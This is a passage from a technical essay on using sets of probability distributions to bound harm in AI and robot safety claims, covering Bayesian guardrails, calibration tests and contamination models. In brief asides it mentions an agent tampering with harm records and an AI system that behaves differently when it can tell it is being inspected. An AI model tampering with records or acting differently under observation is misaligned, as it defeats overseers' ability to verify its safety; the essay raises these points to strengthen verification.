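at every step and for every action. This holds from the first observation. The proof uses the fact that the inverse of the true theory's posterior never grows on average, so there is at most a probability $\delta$ that the posterior ever falls below $\delta$ times the prior. Unless that happens, the true theory stays in the kept set.

Both bounds require the prior to give the true theory positive weight. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) calls this condition a grain of truth, following Kalai and Lehrer. Suppose the corridor's modellers consider only $p = 0.2$ and $p = 0.6$, and the truth is 0.35. The posterior then settles on 0.2, because 0.2 is closer than 0.6 to 0.35 in relative entropy, and the guardrail estimates the collision probability as 0.002 when it is 0.0035. Listing more values reduces the error, but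 no prior can give positive weight to every number between 0.2 and 0.6. Other theorems show that the posterior concentrates near the truth in smooth cases like this one. A confidence set needs no prior, but the true member must still be in $K$.

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a simulated agent that repeatedly chooses one of ten actions. The rewards depend on a hidden vector of ten binary digits, so there are 1,024 theories, each given equal prior weight. An episode lasts at most 25 steps and ends early in an explosion if a reward is too high. With a small $\alpha$, the guardrail for dependent data blocked almost everything, and explosions and rewards were rare. With $\alpha$ close to 1, it blocked little, and explosions were common. At intermediate values, it performed about as well as averaging over the posterior.

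The guarantee covers only very small values of $\alpha$. With 1,024 equally likely theories and $\delta = 0.05$, $\alpha$ has to be below 0.00005, so theories with a posterior of one in 20,000 can be included. For larger $\alpha$, the guardrail's estimate was at or above the true harm probability far more often than the theory guarantees. But for actions with a true harm probability of 0.5, a large $\alpha$ usually led to an underestimate. The estimates did well overall because of the less dangerous actions, where accuracy matters least.

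Some theories can't be told apart however long the log is. For example, "harm" could mean that harm has occurred in one theory and that somebody has recorded harm in another. Both theories make the same predictions as long as the recording works. The guardrail can keep both and act on the more cautious one, which is useful if an agent might tamper with the records.

Later work changes what the guarantee depends on. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue that the kind of training process they describe is unlikely to produce a predictor that causes harm despite a guardrail. They measure harm by the Bayesian posterior, not the true distribution, and exclude harm from honest mistakes due to lack of data, so the result gives no protection against a hazard that the posterior misses. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026)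 describes an agent that hands control to a trusted mentor when its prior indicates risk. The paper proves that the agent's own policy doesn't trigger any given simple event before a mentor does, so the agent's safety depends on the mentor. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) stays closer to a confidence set. It proves that a learning agent meets its safety constraint in every episode with probability $1-\delta$, provided that its learned sets of models are well calibrated.

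### Two ways to refute the reading

The observed frequency can settle outside the credal set. Suppose somebody steps out on 65% of passes, but the set only includes probabilities up to 0.6. If $p = 0.6$, Hoeffding's inequality says that the probability of a gap of 0.05 or more between $p$ and the observed frequency after $n$ passes is at most $2e^{-0.005n}$, which falls to 5% at about 740 passes. Every other member of the set is further from 0.65, so the analyst can reject them too. An exact binomial calculation needs only about half as many passes. In either case, the analyst has to fix the number of passes in advance, because checking after every pass and stopping at the first bad result raises false alarms more than 5% of the time.

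The distribution can also drift while staying inside the set, as in the earlier corridor log with rates of 0.3 and then 0.5. An analyst can test for this without knowing $p$. Under the fixed-member reading, every ordering of the same outcomes is equally likely, whichever member is true. So the analyst can shuffle the log thousands of times and count how often the two halves differ by at least as much as they did in the original order. If they almost never do, the analyst can reject all members at once.

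The analyst can use the same method to test independence by counting how often neighbouring passes have the same outcome. Independent passes with $p = 0.4$ match their neighbours 52% of the time. For the doorway that stays busy or empty for ten passes at a time, the figure is about 95%, although both logs have the same long-run frequency.

A small drift, such as a change from 0.39 to 0.41 halfway through 1,000 passes, would usually go unnoticed. We also cannot use a log to rule out a change that starts after the log ends.

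### Calibration tests for sets of classifiers

Frequencies are harder to check when each situation arises only once. An image classifier may give a set of distributions over labels for each image, but most datasets have only one label per image. Researchers test for calibration instead. A classifier is calibrated if the labels it gives a probability of 0.7 are correct 70% of the time.

Mortier, Bengs and colleagues (2022), in *On the Calibration of Probabilistic Classifier Sets*, test whether a set of classifiers has any weighted mixture, with the same weights for every input, that is calibrated. They search for the mixture with the smallest calibration error on real labels. They then draw mixtures at random, generate artificial labels from each one and measure how large the error gets by chance when a mixture is exactly right. If the smallest real error exceeds the 95th percentile of these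 chance errors, they reject the whole set.

They applied the test to six datasets, using ensembles of ten separately trained neural networks among other models. The test rejected one of ten ensembles when it used only the probability of the predicted label, and six when it used every label's probability. A calibrated mixture can also be less accurate. For one ensemble on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, weighting the networks for calibration cut the calibration error from 0.168 to 0.015 but lowered accuracy from 83% to 76%.

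Jürgens, Mortier and colleagues (2025), in *A calibration test for evaluating set-based epistemic uncertainty representations*, let the weights vary with the input, because some classifiers may be better on some images. A neural network learns the weights from separate data. Across 12 combinations of model and error measure per dataset, the test rejected calibration in 4 on CIFAR-10 and in 8 on CIFAR-100, which has more classes. The results depended heavily on the error measure. For one CIFAR-100 ensemble, the p-value was 1.0 with one measure and 0.0 with another.

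Passing such a test is weak evidence that the set contains the truth. Jürgens and colleagues give the example of three equally common classes and an input that fully determines the label. A classifier that always gives each class a probability of 1/3 is calibrated, although it is wrong about every input. If one of those classes were "harmful", the classifier would assign a risk of 1/3 to inputs that are certain to cause harm. Failing the test is more informative, since a set that contains the truth for every input is always calibrated.

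Both tests assume independent draws from one distribution. Weights that vary with the input don't change this, because the same image gets the same mixture whenever it appears. Neither test uses the order of the data. In the corridor log that drifts from 0.3 to 0.5, a constant forecast of 0.4 matches the overall frequency, so it would pass a calibration test.

In *Credal Two-Sample Tests of Epistemic Uncertainty*, Chau, Schrab and colleagues (2024) can test directly whether a distribution belongs to a set because they assume many independent samples from that distribution. Their credal set contains all mixtures of several sources, such as insulin measurements from several hospitals. They use part of the data to find the mixture closest to the new sample, then use the rest to test whether the two differ. In simulations with three sources, splitting the data in a fixed ratio caused too many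 false rejections, even with large samples. When the share of data used for estimation grew with the sample size, the false rejection rate converged to the intended 5%. They suggest using the test when a model is first deployed, to check whether the first data from the new setting fit the assumed set.

Chau and colleagues also describe a case where evidence can enlarge the set. Data from a new hospital either leave the set of mixtures unchanged or expand it, because the set represents ignorance about how to weight the hospitals. Data shrink a credal set only if they come from the distribution that the claim is about.

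When many people have labelled the same image, their votes can stand in for the true distribution. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) uses such votes for CIFAR-10 to measure coverage, the share of images whose true distribution lies in the predicted set. Coverage depends on how one defines the set. The software library *probly* (2026) can test either whether the true distribution is a mixture of the members or whether each label's probability is within the members' range. The second test is easier to pass. If two members give (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), then (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) is within every range but is not a mixture of the two.

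*Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) proves a coverage guarantee that needs only exchangeable data. However, its sets cover the prediction of a larger model, so any error in that model carries over. Coverage is also averaged over inputs, so sets that cover the prediction for 95% of inputs could miss it for exactly those where harm is likely.

### The safety claim and its shared error

Let $h(p)$ be the probability of harm per trial under member $p$. A safety claim on this reading has the form: with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the data behind the confidence set $C$, the probability of harm on every future trial is at most

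$$\max_{p \in C} h(p),$$

as long as the member stays the same. After 3,000 clean trials, for example, the limit is 0.001 and $\delta$ is 0.05. A reader who sees only the 0.001 may overlook a number fifty times larger, the chance that the tests produced a limit that is too low.

The difference matters most when many copies of a system rely on the same tests. Suppose a manufacturer sells 1,000 identical robots based on one log of 3,000 trials without a failure. If the true failure probability is 0.0015, it is 0.0015 for every robot. If each robot had been a different design with its own tests, the errors would have been separate, and the manufacturer would expect at most about 50 of the 1,000 limits to be wrong. With one shared log, the limits are either all right or all wrong, so selling more robots doesn't average out the error.

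Reducing $\delta$ takes relatively few extra trials, since the number of trials grows only with $\ln(1/\delta)$. Reducing it from 0.05 to 0.001 while keeping the limit at 0.001 takes 6,905 clean trials instead of 2,995. A large fleet also reveals a shared error quickly. If the true failure probability were 0.003, then 1,000 robots making ten passes each would have about 30 failures, where the limit allows an average of at most 10. This is a useful check for minor failures but not for catastrophic ones, because it detects the error only after failures have happened.

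No choice of $\delta$ protects against a change in the member. A software update that reaches every robot on the same night can change the whole fleet's failure probability, so the 3,000 trials of the old version can be used as evidence about the new one only if somebody can show that the update left the member unchanged.

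## A distribution chosen anew at each step

On the step-by-step reading, the probability of the next outcome always comes from some member of the credal set $K$, whatever has happened so far:

$$P(\,\cdot \mid x_1,\dots,x_{k-1}) \in K \quad \text{for every step } k \text{ and every history } x_1,\dots,x_{k-1}.$$

In the hospital corridor, this means the chance of somebody stepping out on the next pass is always between 0.2 and 0.6. The chance can follow any pattern within that interval. It could stay at 0.4 for a year, change with the visiting hours or jump after every pass.

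Proofs usually treat nature as an adversary in order to cover every rule of selection at once. A bound that holds against the worst rule also holds for a timetable, a habit, a slow trend or pure chance, so the modellers don't need to know which of these is at work. The reading therefore applies even where nobody wants to do harm.

With two extreme members of the credal set and ten steps with two outcomes each, there are $2^{1023}$ rules, far too many to check one by one. *Imprecise Markov Chains and Their Limit Behaviour* (De Cooman, Hermans and Quaeghebeur, 2008) avoids checking them all by working backwards from the last step, as in the example of the two-day machine. This takes one small maximisation for each of the 1,023 histories, or far fewer if the credal set depends only on the current state and the harm only on the final one.

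### What nature may know

The worst case depends on which inputs the modellers allow the selection rule to use. If the rule uses only the time, its choices are fixed in advance, which is enough to cover shifts, seasons, wear and the date on which testing ends. If it also uses past outcomes, its choices can vary with them, which raised the two-day machine's upper bound on damage from 0.56 to 0.72.

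Nature may also see the agent's latest action before picking a distribution. Suppose a robot can take a left or a right corridor, and a trolley blocks exactly one of them, the left one with a probability between 0.2 and 0.6. The robot tosses a fair coin to choose. If nature has to pick before the toss, the robot meets the trolley with probability 0.5, whatever nature picks. If nature picks after seeing which way the robot turns, the probability can be 0.6 when the robot goes left and 0.8 when it goes right, which averages 0.7. So randomising protects the robot only if the people who move the trolley can't see which way it is going.

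The modellers also have to specify what nature's choice can't depend on. The collision bound of 0.006 assumes that the brakes fail to prevent a collision one time in a hundred, whichever member nature picks. Suppose instead that the floor is wet on 1% of passes, and that whenever it is wet, the brakes fail and somebody steps out. The robot then hits somebody on 1% of passes, even if the overall chance of somebody stepping out never exceeds 0.6.

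### Frequencies that need not settle

If the same member of the set applies at every step, the observed frequency settles at that member's probability, by the ordinary law of large numbers, but it may never settle if a new member can be chosen each time. For example, suppose the probability alternates between 0.6 and 0.2 in blocks, each ten times as long as everything before it. The running frequency would then swing between about 0.57 and 0.23 forever. The law of large numbers for credal sets still guarantees that the frequency can't stay outside the interval from 0.2 to 0.6.

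De Cooman and Miranda (2008), in *Weak and Strong Laws of Large Numbers for Coherent Lower Previsions*, proved a very general version. Let $X_1,\dots,X_N$ be quantities that each vary over a range of at most $B$, and suppose that the expected value of each one, given any history, lies between $m$ and $M$. Then for every $\varepsilon > 0$ and every rule of selection,

$$P\Big(m-\varepsilon \le \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} X_k \le M+\varepsilon\Big) \ge 1-2e^{-N\varepsilon^2/4B^2}.$$

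The law assumes that the quantities are bounded and that $m$ and $M$ remain valid after every history. It doesn't require the steps to be independent or have the same distribution.

The proof uses an imaginary bettor who, before each pass, stakes a small fraction $\delta$ of their capital on somebody stepping out, at a price of 0.6. The pass multiplies the capital by $1+\delta(X_k-0.6)$, where $X_k$ is 1 if somebody steps out and 0 otherwise. Since the chance is never above 0.6, no bet gains on average. A bettor who starts with 1 therefore has expected capital of at most 1 at the end, and at most a one in a thousand chance of having 1,000. But if people stepped out on 65% of a long run of passes, a suitable $\delta$ would make the capital grow exponentially, so such a run must be exponentially unlikely. Betting against somebody stepping out, at odds based on 0.2, gives the lower limit.

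*Concentration Inequalities and Laws of Large Numbers under Epistemic Irrelevance* (Cozman, 2008) improved the exponent to $-2N\varepsilon^2/B^2$, the same as in Hoeffding's inequality. For a margin of 0.05 at 95% confidence, this cuts the number of passes from about 5,900 to about 740. Hoeffding's inequality gives the same number for a fixed member of the set, so for this purpose, choosing a new distribution at each step requires no extra passes.

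Cozman also shows that one can't relax the phrase "after every history" very far. Suppose that under one law in the set, somebody steps out on every pass. Under a second law, there is a 0.9 probability that somebody steps out on every pass and a 0.1 probability that nobody ever does. Before the first pass, the chance that somebody steps out is between 0.9 and 1 under both laws. If nobody steps out on the first pass, the chance for the next pass is 0 under the second law. If a modeller exempts this history from the condition because the first law rules it out, the law of large numbers fails, since the long-run frequency is 0 with probability 0.1 under the second law.

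For infinite runs, De Cooman and Miranda's result implies that, with probability one,

$$m \;\le\; \liminf_{N\to\infty}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}X_k \;\le\; \limsup_{N\to\infty}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}X_k \;\le\; M.$$

The two middle terms are the lowest and highest values to which the running average keeps returning. This version needs countable additivity, the usual axiom for probabilities of infinitely many events. Without it, a version about finite stretches of any length still holds.

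Maccheroni and Marinacci (2005), in *A Strong Law of Large Numbers for Capacities*, had already proved these limits under stronger assumptions. They start from a lower probability that is "totally monotone", which means that a random set can generate it. In the corridor, the random set has somebody step out on 20% of passes and nobody on 40%, and it leaves the remaining 40% to nature, so the long-run frequency must lie between 0.2 and 0.6. Their theorem also requires bounded, identically distributed quantities that are independent in pairs, and either the quantities or the lower probability must meet a continuity condition. Quantities with finitely many values meet it automatically. They point out that in some of these models the average fails to converge with probability one.

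The interval may also depend on the history; for example, it may be higher after a fire alarm. *Imprecise probability trees* (2008) gives a law for models in which each history has its own set of distributions. The average outcome must be close to or above the average of the lower bounds that applied along the way, and close to or below the average of the upper bounds.

### What would refute the reading

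An analyst can reject the step-by-step reading if the frequency over a long log, or over part of it, is too far outside the interval. Suppose somebody steps out on 450 of 1,000 passes, a frequency well inside the interval, but 200 of the 1,000 passes fall at shift changes and somebody steps out on 150 of those. If the chance never exceeds 0.6, Cozman's inequality puts the probability of a frequency of 0.75 or more over 200 passes at no more than about one in 8,000.

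The analyst has to fix the rule for picking passes beforehand, and the rule can't use a pass's outcome to decide whether to pick it. Otherwise the analyst could pick only the passes on which somebody stepped out and get a frequency of 1. An analyst who tries 20 rules should multiply the error probability by 20, which here still leaves it at about one in 400.

Fröhlich and Williamson (2024), in *Data Models With Two Manifestations of Imprecision*, prove for pre-set choices that the frequency along any such rule stays within the closed convex hull of the members in the long run. With history-dependent choices, the rule may also use past outcomes, because the bettor in the proof above can decline to bet on the passes the rule doesn't select. A rule that uses anything else, such as the weather, tests a stronger claim, because the chance could be between 0.2 and 0.6 given the log so far but 0.9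 on rainy days. So when the modellers list what nature's choice may depend on, they also determine which tests are fair.

A running frequency that moves within the interval, as in the drifting corridor log, does not refute the model. Fröhlich and Williamson show that, for an interval of probabilities, the running frequency can settle at any point in the interval or keep sweeping across any closed part of it.

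The wider the set, the fewer logs can count against it, and no log can count against the set of all distributions. If the chance of somebody stepping out can be anything from 0 to 1, then for any log there is a schedule that gives probability 1 to each outcome in the log. Fröhlich and Williamson call this model fully vacuous because it doesn't constrain any event that might or might not happen.

A safety claim can still use it. Even if somebody steps out every time, brakes that fail one time in a hundred keep the collision probability per pass at 0.01. This meets a cap of 0.01, and the claim then depends only on the brakes, which engineers can test.

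### Can a set of distributions be a frequency?

Many people understand a probability as the value an outcome's frequency settles at in the long run, which leaves it unclear what a set of probabilities describes. In *Strictly Frequentist Imprecise Probability*, Fröhlich, Derr and Williamson (2023) answer this by dropping the requirement that frequencies settle. They take a single infinite sequence of outcomes and form a set of probabilities from every value to which its running frequencies keep returning. Conversely, when there are finitely many possible outcomes, they show how to construct a sequence that produces a given set.

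They argue that the belief that frequencies eventually settle is a modelling choice, because finite data can never refute it. They also cite measurements that kept fluctuating over very long periods. *A unified interpretation of probability* (2026) defends the traditional view. It argues that if a frequency fails to settle in an experiment known to be probabilistic, scientists should keep the law and look for the cause of the erratic behaviour. That is good advice for someone investigating the corridor, who might discover the visiting hours. But a verifier needs a model before anyone has found the cause, and the cause may be people who change their behaviour because of the robot.

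A set of long-run frequencies is a poor basis for a claim about single steps, though. In the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, …, the long-run frequency of 1s is exactly 0.5, but anyone who has noticed the pattern can predict every outcome. Long-run frequencies also don't depend on any finite beginning, so a robot that hit somebody on each of its first million passes could have the same frequencies as one that never hit anybody.

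Peter Walley and Terrence Fine tried in 1982 to estimate a lower probability from data. Cuzzolin (2026), in *Statistical inference with belief functions*, gives their estimator as

$$\underline{r}_n(A) = \min\{\, r_j(A) : k(n) \le j \le n \,\},$$

where $r_j(A)$ is the frequency of event $A$ in the first $j$ trials and $k(n)$ is a starting point that moves to infinity as $n$ grows. With 1,000 passes and a starting point of 100, the estimate is the smallest running frequency seen from pass 100 onwards. This works if nature spends long enough at the bottom of the interval. If nature always picks 0.4, the estimate approaches 0.4 and the analyst never learns that 0.2 was possible.

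Walley and Fine's guarantee is correspondingly weak. They show that the lower probability that the estimate is wrong, divided by the lower probability that it is right, goes to zero. But both lower probabilities also go to zero, because some rules make the estimate almost certainly right and others make it almost certainly wrong.

Fine and his colleagues later turned from overall frequencies to frequencies along selected subsequences, in work that includes a 2009 paper by Fierens, Rêgo and Fine. Fröhlich and Williamson illustrate why with two coins whose chances of heads are 1/3 and 2/3. A block of tosses with the 1/3 coin is followed by an equally long block with the 2/3 coin, and the block length doubles after each pair. The running frequency of heads then swings between 4/9 and 1/2. Someone who used that range as their credal set would sell a bet that pays 1 on heads for 1/2. A bettor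 who knew the schedule could buy it whenever the 2/3 coin was in use and gain 1/6 per bet on average. If heads were a failure, an upper limit of 1/2 on the chance of failure per step would be too low at half the steps. An analyst can recover the 1/3 and the 2/3 from subsequences, but only with the right rule for selecting them.

Epstein and Schneider (2003) described repeated experiments of this kind as "independently and indistinguishably distributed", a play on "independent and identically distributed". Repeated draws from a single Ellsberg urn, with replacement, are identically distributed. If each draw instead comes from a new urn of the same kind, the modeller has the same information about every urn and so can't distinguish them, but one may hold 60 green balls and the next none. The frequency of green then only has to stay between 0 and 2/3 in the long run. De Cooman and Miranda show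 that their own law covers Epstein and Schneider's and needs fewer assumptions.

### Does a set that never shrinks ignore evidence?

Suppose somebody steps out on 30% of 10,000 passes, at a steady rate throughout. If the same member of the set applied to every pass, Hoeffding's inequality would narrow the interval to between about 0.286 and 0.314. If the distribution can be chosen anew at each step, the interval still runs from 0.2 to 0.6. A critic would see this as a refusal to learn, and De Cooman and Miranda themselves describe their assumption as the judgement that the subject "can't learn from the past".

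The log is evidence about the distributions chosen at past steps. It is evidence about the next one only if some assumption links them, and the step-by-step reading includes no such assumption. A modeller who finds that absurd for the corridor, where habits probably change slowly, doesn't really hold this reading and should add a limit on the rate of change. In other settings, it is sensible not to draw conclusions about the next step from the log, because an attacker may well behave normally for 10,000 passes in order to be trusted on the next one.

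Some of the interval's width may also come from a pattern that the modellers left out. *Computable Randomness is Inherently Imprecise* (De Cooman and De Bock, 2017) shows that a constant interval can replace precise forecasts that change over time, giving a simpler but less precise model. If the modellers find in the log that people step out mainly during visiting hours, they can use one interval for those hours and a lower one for the rest of the day. They would then be using evidence to replace the model's claim with a better one. Learning which set of distributions is right is a separate problem that needs its own assumptions.

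### The safety claim, and 3,000 clean trials again

The safety claim on this reading is that, on every future step and whatever has happened before it, the probability of harm is at most

$$\max_{p\in K} h(p),$$

where $h(p)$ is the probability of harm under member $p$. The claim survives drift, and it survives people who deliberately time their steps to cause trouble, provided that the chance stays within $K$. If a group of pranksters pushes it to 0.9, the guarantee is gone.

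Allowing the distribution to change at each step raises the upper bound on the chance of a collision. For the corridor, the bound is 0.006 per pass, compared with about 0.0044 from a log of 1,000 passes and a single fixed distribution. Over 100 passes, the chance of at least one collision is at most 45% instead of 36%.

Past trials also support much less. With a fixed member, 3,000 independent trials without a failure limited the failure probability to about 0.001 at 95% confidence. Now let $q_i$ be the failure probability of trial $i$, given that all earlier trials succeeded, and let $\bar q$ be the average of these probabilities over $n$ trials. The probability of a clean log is

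$$\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-q_i) \;\le\; (1-\bar q)^n.$$

For $n = 3{,}000$, this is below 5% once $\bar q$ reaches 0.001. So the log still supports a limit of 0.001, but only on the average failure probability of the trials that have already taken place. Individual trials may have been much more likely to fail. If 30 of them had a failure probability of 9.5% each and the rest had a failure probability of zero, the log would still show no failures 5% of the time.

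The log implies nothing about trial 3,001. If the credal set allows failure probabilities up to 0.01, the upper limit for that trial is 0.01 both before and after testing.

Testers can recover some information by adding an assumption about change. Suppose engineers can show that the failure probability rises by at most one in a million per trial. If it is $Q$ on the next trial, it was at least $Q - 0.000001$ on the last one, at least $Q - 0.000002$ on the one before, and so on. Adding up these minimums shows that a log with no failures would be less than 5% likely if $Q$ were above about 0.0025, so that is the new limit. Further trials barely lower it, because the failure probability could have been zero more than about 2,500 trials ago.

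Random checks are another option. Suppose a company runs a system 100,000 times in a year and inspects 3,000 randomly chosen runs. If at least 0.1% of all the runs fail, the chance that the sample contains no failure is below 5%. A clean sample therefore limits the failure rate for the whole year, including uninspected runs, even if the failure probability changed during the year. This works only if inspection doesn't affect whether a run fails, so it would not work for an AI system that can tell when somebody is checking.

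## Perturbations of one precise model

The sensitivity reading suits engineers who largely trust one precise model. They calculate with this base model and use the credal set only to check whether their conclusion would still hold if the model were somewhat wrong.

Suppose a delivery robot makes runs of 100 steps. Under its base model, the probability of harm during a run is 0.001, a tenth of the 0.01 that the specification allows. A sensitivity analysis measures how large an error in the model can be without the probability of harm exceeding that limit.

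### Robust Bayesian analysis and Huber's contamination model

The practice developed in Bayesian statistics, where an analyst must start from a prior and sensible analysts may choose different ones. Berger's *An Overview of Robust Bayesian Analysis* defines robust Bayesian analysis as the study of how sensitive Bayesian answers are to uncertain inputs. The term "sensitivity analysis" is used more broadly, for any model with an unknown true process. Lavine's *Prior Influence in Bayesian Statistics* (1987) quotes a standard Berger had set a year earlier, that an answer is good only if it would be about the same for any reasonable prior and any reasonable model of the data.

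*Sets of Prior Probabilities and Bayesian Robustness* (Pericchi, 1998) contrasts robust Bayesian analysis, where each prior in the set has to be reasonable on its own, with an approach where only the set as a whole has to be. So if a robot fails a sensitivity analysis because of one member of the set, its makers can fairly object that this member is absurd. Pericchi varies only the prior because statisticians have better tools for checking the model of the data, although errors in that model usually matter more. In a safety case the world model itself is in doubt, so the analyst has to vary the model.

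The statistician Peter Huber gave this kind of doubt a simple form in the 1960s. Huber was studying measurements that mostly follow a known distribution but include a small fraction of gross errors. In Huber's contamination model, the credal set contains every distribution of the form

$$P = (1-\varepsilon)P_0 + \varepsilon Q,$$

where $P_0$ is the base model, $\varepsilon$ is a number between 0 and 1, and $Q$ can be any distribution at all. One can picture a coin toss before each run. With probability $1-\varepsilon$ the base model applies, and with probability $\varepsilon$ something else happens, about which the analyst assumes nothing. Berger and Berliner (1986), in *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, applied the same form to priors.

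If the base model gives harm the probability $p_0$, a member of the set gives it $(1-\varepsilon)p_0 + \varepsilon Q(\text{harm})$. This is largest when $Q$ makes harm certain and smallest when $Q$ rules harm out, so

$$\overline{P}(\text{harm}) = (1-\varepsilon)p_0 + \varepsilon, \qquad \underline{P}(\text{harm}) = (1-\varepsilon)p_0.$$

With $p_0 = 0.001$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the upper probability is $0.99 \times 0.001 + 0.01 = 0.01099$. The robot now fails, and almost all of the upper probability comes from the doubt about the model.

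In *Perturbation bounds and degree of imprecision for uniquely convergent imprecise Markov chains*, Škulj (2016) gives the version for expected values, in which the largest possible value replaces certain harm. If the worst conceivable accident costs £10 million, a 1% doubt raises the expected cost of every run by up to £100,000. If the cost has no known upper limit, even the smallest doubt makes the upper expected cost infinite.

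A related set contains every distribution within total variation distance $\varepsilon$ of the base model, meaning that no event's probability differs by more than $\varepsilon$. *A General Decision Theory for Huber's ε-Contamination Model* (2015) notes that this set contains the contamination set. For the robot, the two sets give nearly the same upper probability, 0.01099 for contamination and 0.011 for total variation. But the same interval can come from quite different base models. The corridor interval from 0.2 to 0.6 contains everything within total variation distance 0.2 of the base model $p = 0.4$, and it is also the contamination set around $p = 1/3$ with $\varepsilon = 0.4$. A reader can't recover the base model from the interval, so the analyst has to state it.

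### The tipping point

The analyst knows the base probability $p_0$ and the limit $L$, but usually has no firm value for $\varepsilon$. It therefore makes sense to run the calculation backwards and find the $\varepsilon$ at which the upper probability reaches the limit:

$$(1-\varepsilon)p_0 + \varepsilon = L \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \varepsilon^* = \frac{L-p_0}{1-p_0} = \frac{0.009}{0.999} \approx 0.009.$$

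This tipping point is the natural output of the method because the analyst can calculate it without defending any particular $\varepsilon$. Readers can compare it with how often they think the model is wrong. Someone who thinks the model misses what happens on one run in 200 will accept the robot, while someone who thinks it does so on one run in 50 won't.

The tipping point can never be higher than the limit. If engineers make the robot ten times safer, so that $p_0$ falls to 0.0001, the tipping point rises only from 0.0090 to 0.0099. If the limit is one in a million, the model has to be right on all but one run in a million, however safe the robot is.

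Engineers can gain much more by limiting the damage in cases outside the model. Suppose the robot is so light and slow that it would cause harm on at most a tenth of the runs the model gets wrong. The upper probability is then $(1-\varepsilon)p_0 + 0.1\varepsilon$, and the tipping point rises tenfold, to about 0.09. This assumption restricts $Q$. Berger and Berliner restrict their contaminating priors for a similar reason, for example to those with a single peak. But the argument for the restriction can't rely on the base model, because it has to hold when that model fails.

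### One error per run or one at every step

Dalrymple and colleagues apply $\varepsilon$ to each step, rather than once to a whole run as above. They do this in a footnote, where they respond to the objection that the world is too complex to model accurately. They conclude that if the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ per step over $n$ steps, a policy proved to satisfy its specification in the model will satisfy it in reality with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and 100 steps, this bound is $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$, so even a flawless proof would guarantee only a 37% chance of meeting the specification.

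The delivery robot has a small probability $p_0$ of causing harm per run even in the base model, so its upper probability of harm per run becomes $1-(1-\varepsilon)^{100}(1-p_0)$.

| $\varepsilon$ | Applied once per run | Applied at each of 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0011 | 0.011 |
| 0.001 | 0.0020 | 0.096 |
| 0.01 | 0.011 | 0.63 |

*Upper probability of harm during a run when the base model gives 0.001.*

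The tipping point per step is about 0.00009, a hundredth of the tipping point per run. If an analyst writes "we allow for a 1% model error" without saying whether the error is per step or per run, the result could be anywhere between 0.011 and 0.63.

The right version depends on how the model could be wrong. If somebody measured the braking distance incorrectly, the model is wrong at every step of every run. If the model leaves out spills and trailing cables, each step brings a new chance of meeting one. For a single run, a 1% chance that the model is wrong everywhere and a 1% share of runs that fall outside it both give a 1% chance of failure. Over 1,000 runs, the chance that the model fails at least once is still 1% in the first case but, if the failures are independent, more than 99.9% in the second.

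The formula in the footnote also needs a stronger condition than its wording suggests. It guarantees $0.99^{100}$ only if the chance of an error is at most 0.01 after every history in which the model has been right so far. This is the step-by-step condition from the previous section, applied to a contamination set. An overall error probability of 0.01 at each step is not enough. Suppose the model is wrong at exactly one step of every run, and each of the 100 steps is equally likely to be that step. The model is then wrong with probability 0.01 at each step, yet it never holds for a whole run. If it is instead wrong at every step of 1% of runs and at no step of the others, the error probability at each step is still 0.01, but the model holds throughout with probability 0.99.

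Errors don't always build up this way. Škulj studies contaminated Markov chains, in which the next state depends only on the current one, and bounds how far the contamination can shift the probabilities of the state at a later time. The bound depends on a coefficient $\rho$, which measures how much difference the current state makes to the next one. For a single precise chain and a known starting distribution, the shift never exceeds

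$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\rho(1-\varepsilon)}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\rho = 0.6$, the bound is about 0.025 after any number of steps. It could be useful for a model of whether the corridor is crowded, since a crowd at noon has little effect on the evening. But the bound applies to the state at one moment, while most safety limits concern whether harm has happened at any time. If a chain records past harm, that record is permanent, so $\rho$ is close to 1 and the bound is of little use.

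### How large should the set be?

Many analysts rely on expert judgment to set $\varepsilon$, which Berger and Berliner describe as the amount of error in the base prior that someone considers possible. Experts may well agree that a model is "about 99% right", but the robot's verdict changes at 99.1%, and few people can judge a model that precisely.

An analyst with a log of independent trials can tie $\varepsilon$ to the amount of data. *An Imprecise SHAP as a Tool for Explaining the Class Probability Distributions* (2021) links contamination sets, which it uses to explain classifiers trained on little data, to the imprecise Dirichlet model. This model in effect adds $s$ imaginary observations with unknown outcomes to the $n$ real ones, which makes $\varepsilon = s/(n+s)$. With three harmful runs in 3,000 and $s = 2$, the upper probability is 5/3,002, or about 0.0017. This $\varepsilon$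 covers only the shortage of data, not a change in conditions after the log ends.

Another option is a divergence ball, the set of all distributions within some chosen distance of the base model. Economists and control engineers often measure the distance by relative entropy, the kl function from the discussion of fixed members. For the robot, the worst-case probability in the ball reaches the limit of 0.01 at a radius of $\mathrm{kl}(0.01,\,0.001) \approx 0.014$. If the base model gives an event probability zero, so does every distribution in a relative-entropy ball, whatever the radius. This is a serious weakness in safety work, because the ball can include distributions that make a known hazard more likely but none that allow for a hazard the modellers forgot. A contamination set can include both kinds because $Q$ is unrestricted.

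The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent proposed a way to choose the radius from data. Their *Wanting Robustness in Macroeconomics* describes a decision-maker who distrusts a model and wants rules that work well across a set of models around it. In *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk*, Anderson, Hansen and Sargent (2003) fill that set with alternatives that would be hard to distinguish from the base model using the available data.

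Their measure is the detection-error probability. It is based on a likelihood-ratio test between the base model and one alternative, which picks whichever model gives a log of the available length the higher probability. The detection-error probability is the average of the test's error rates when the base model is true and when the alternative is true. It is 0.5 if the log is useless for telling the models apart, and close to 0 if the test is almost always right.

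Suppose the analyst admits every constant harm probability above 0.001 for which the detection-error probability is at least 10%. With 300 test runs, the highest admitted value is about 0.011, so the robot fails. That value falls to about 0.003 with 3,000 runs and about 0.0015 with 30,000, so the robot passes in both cases. A longer log shrinks the set, as it does for a fixed member.

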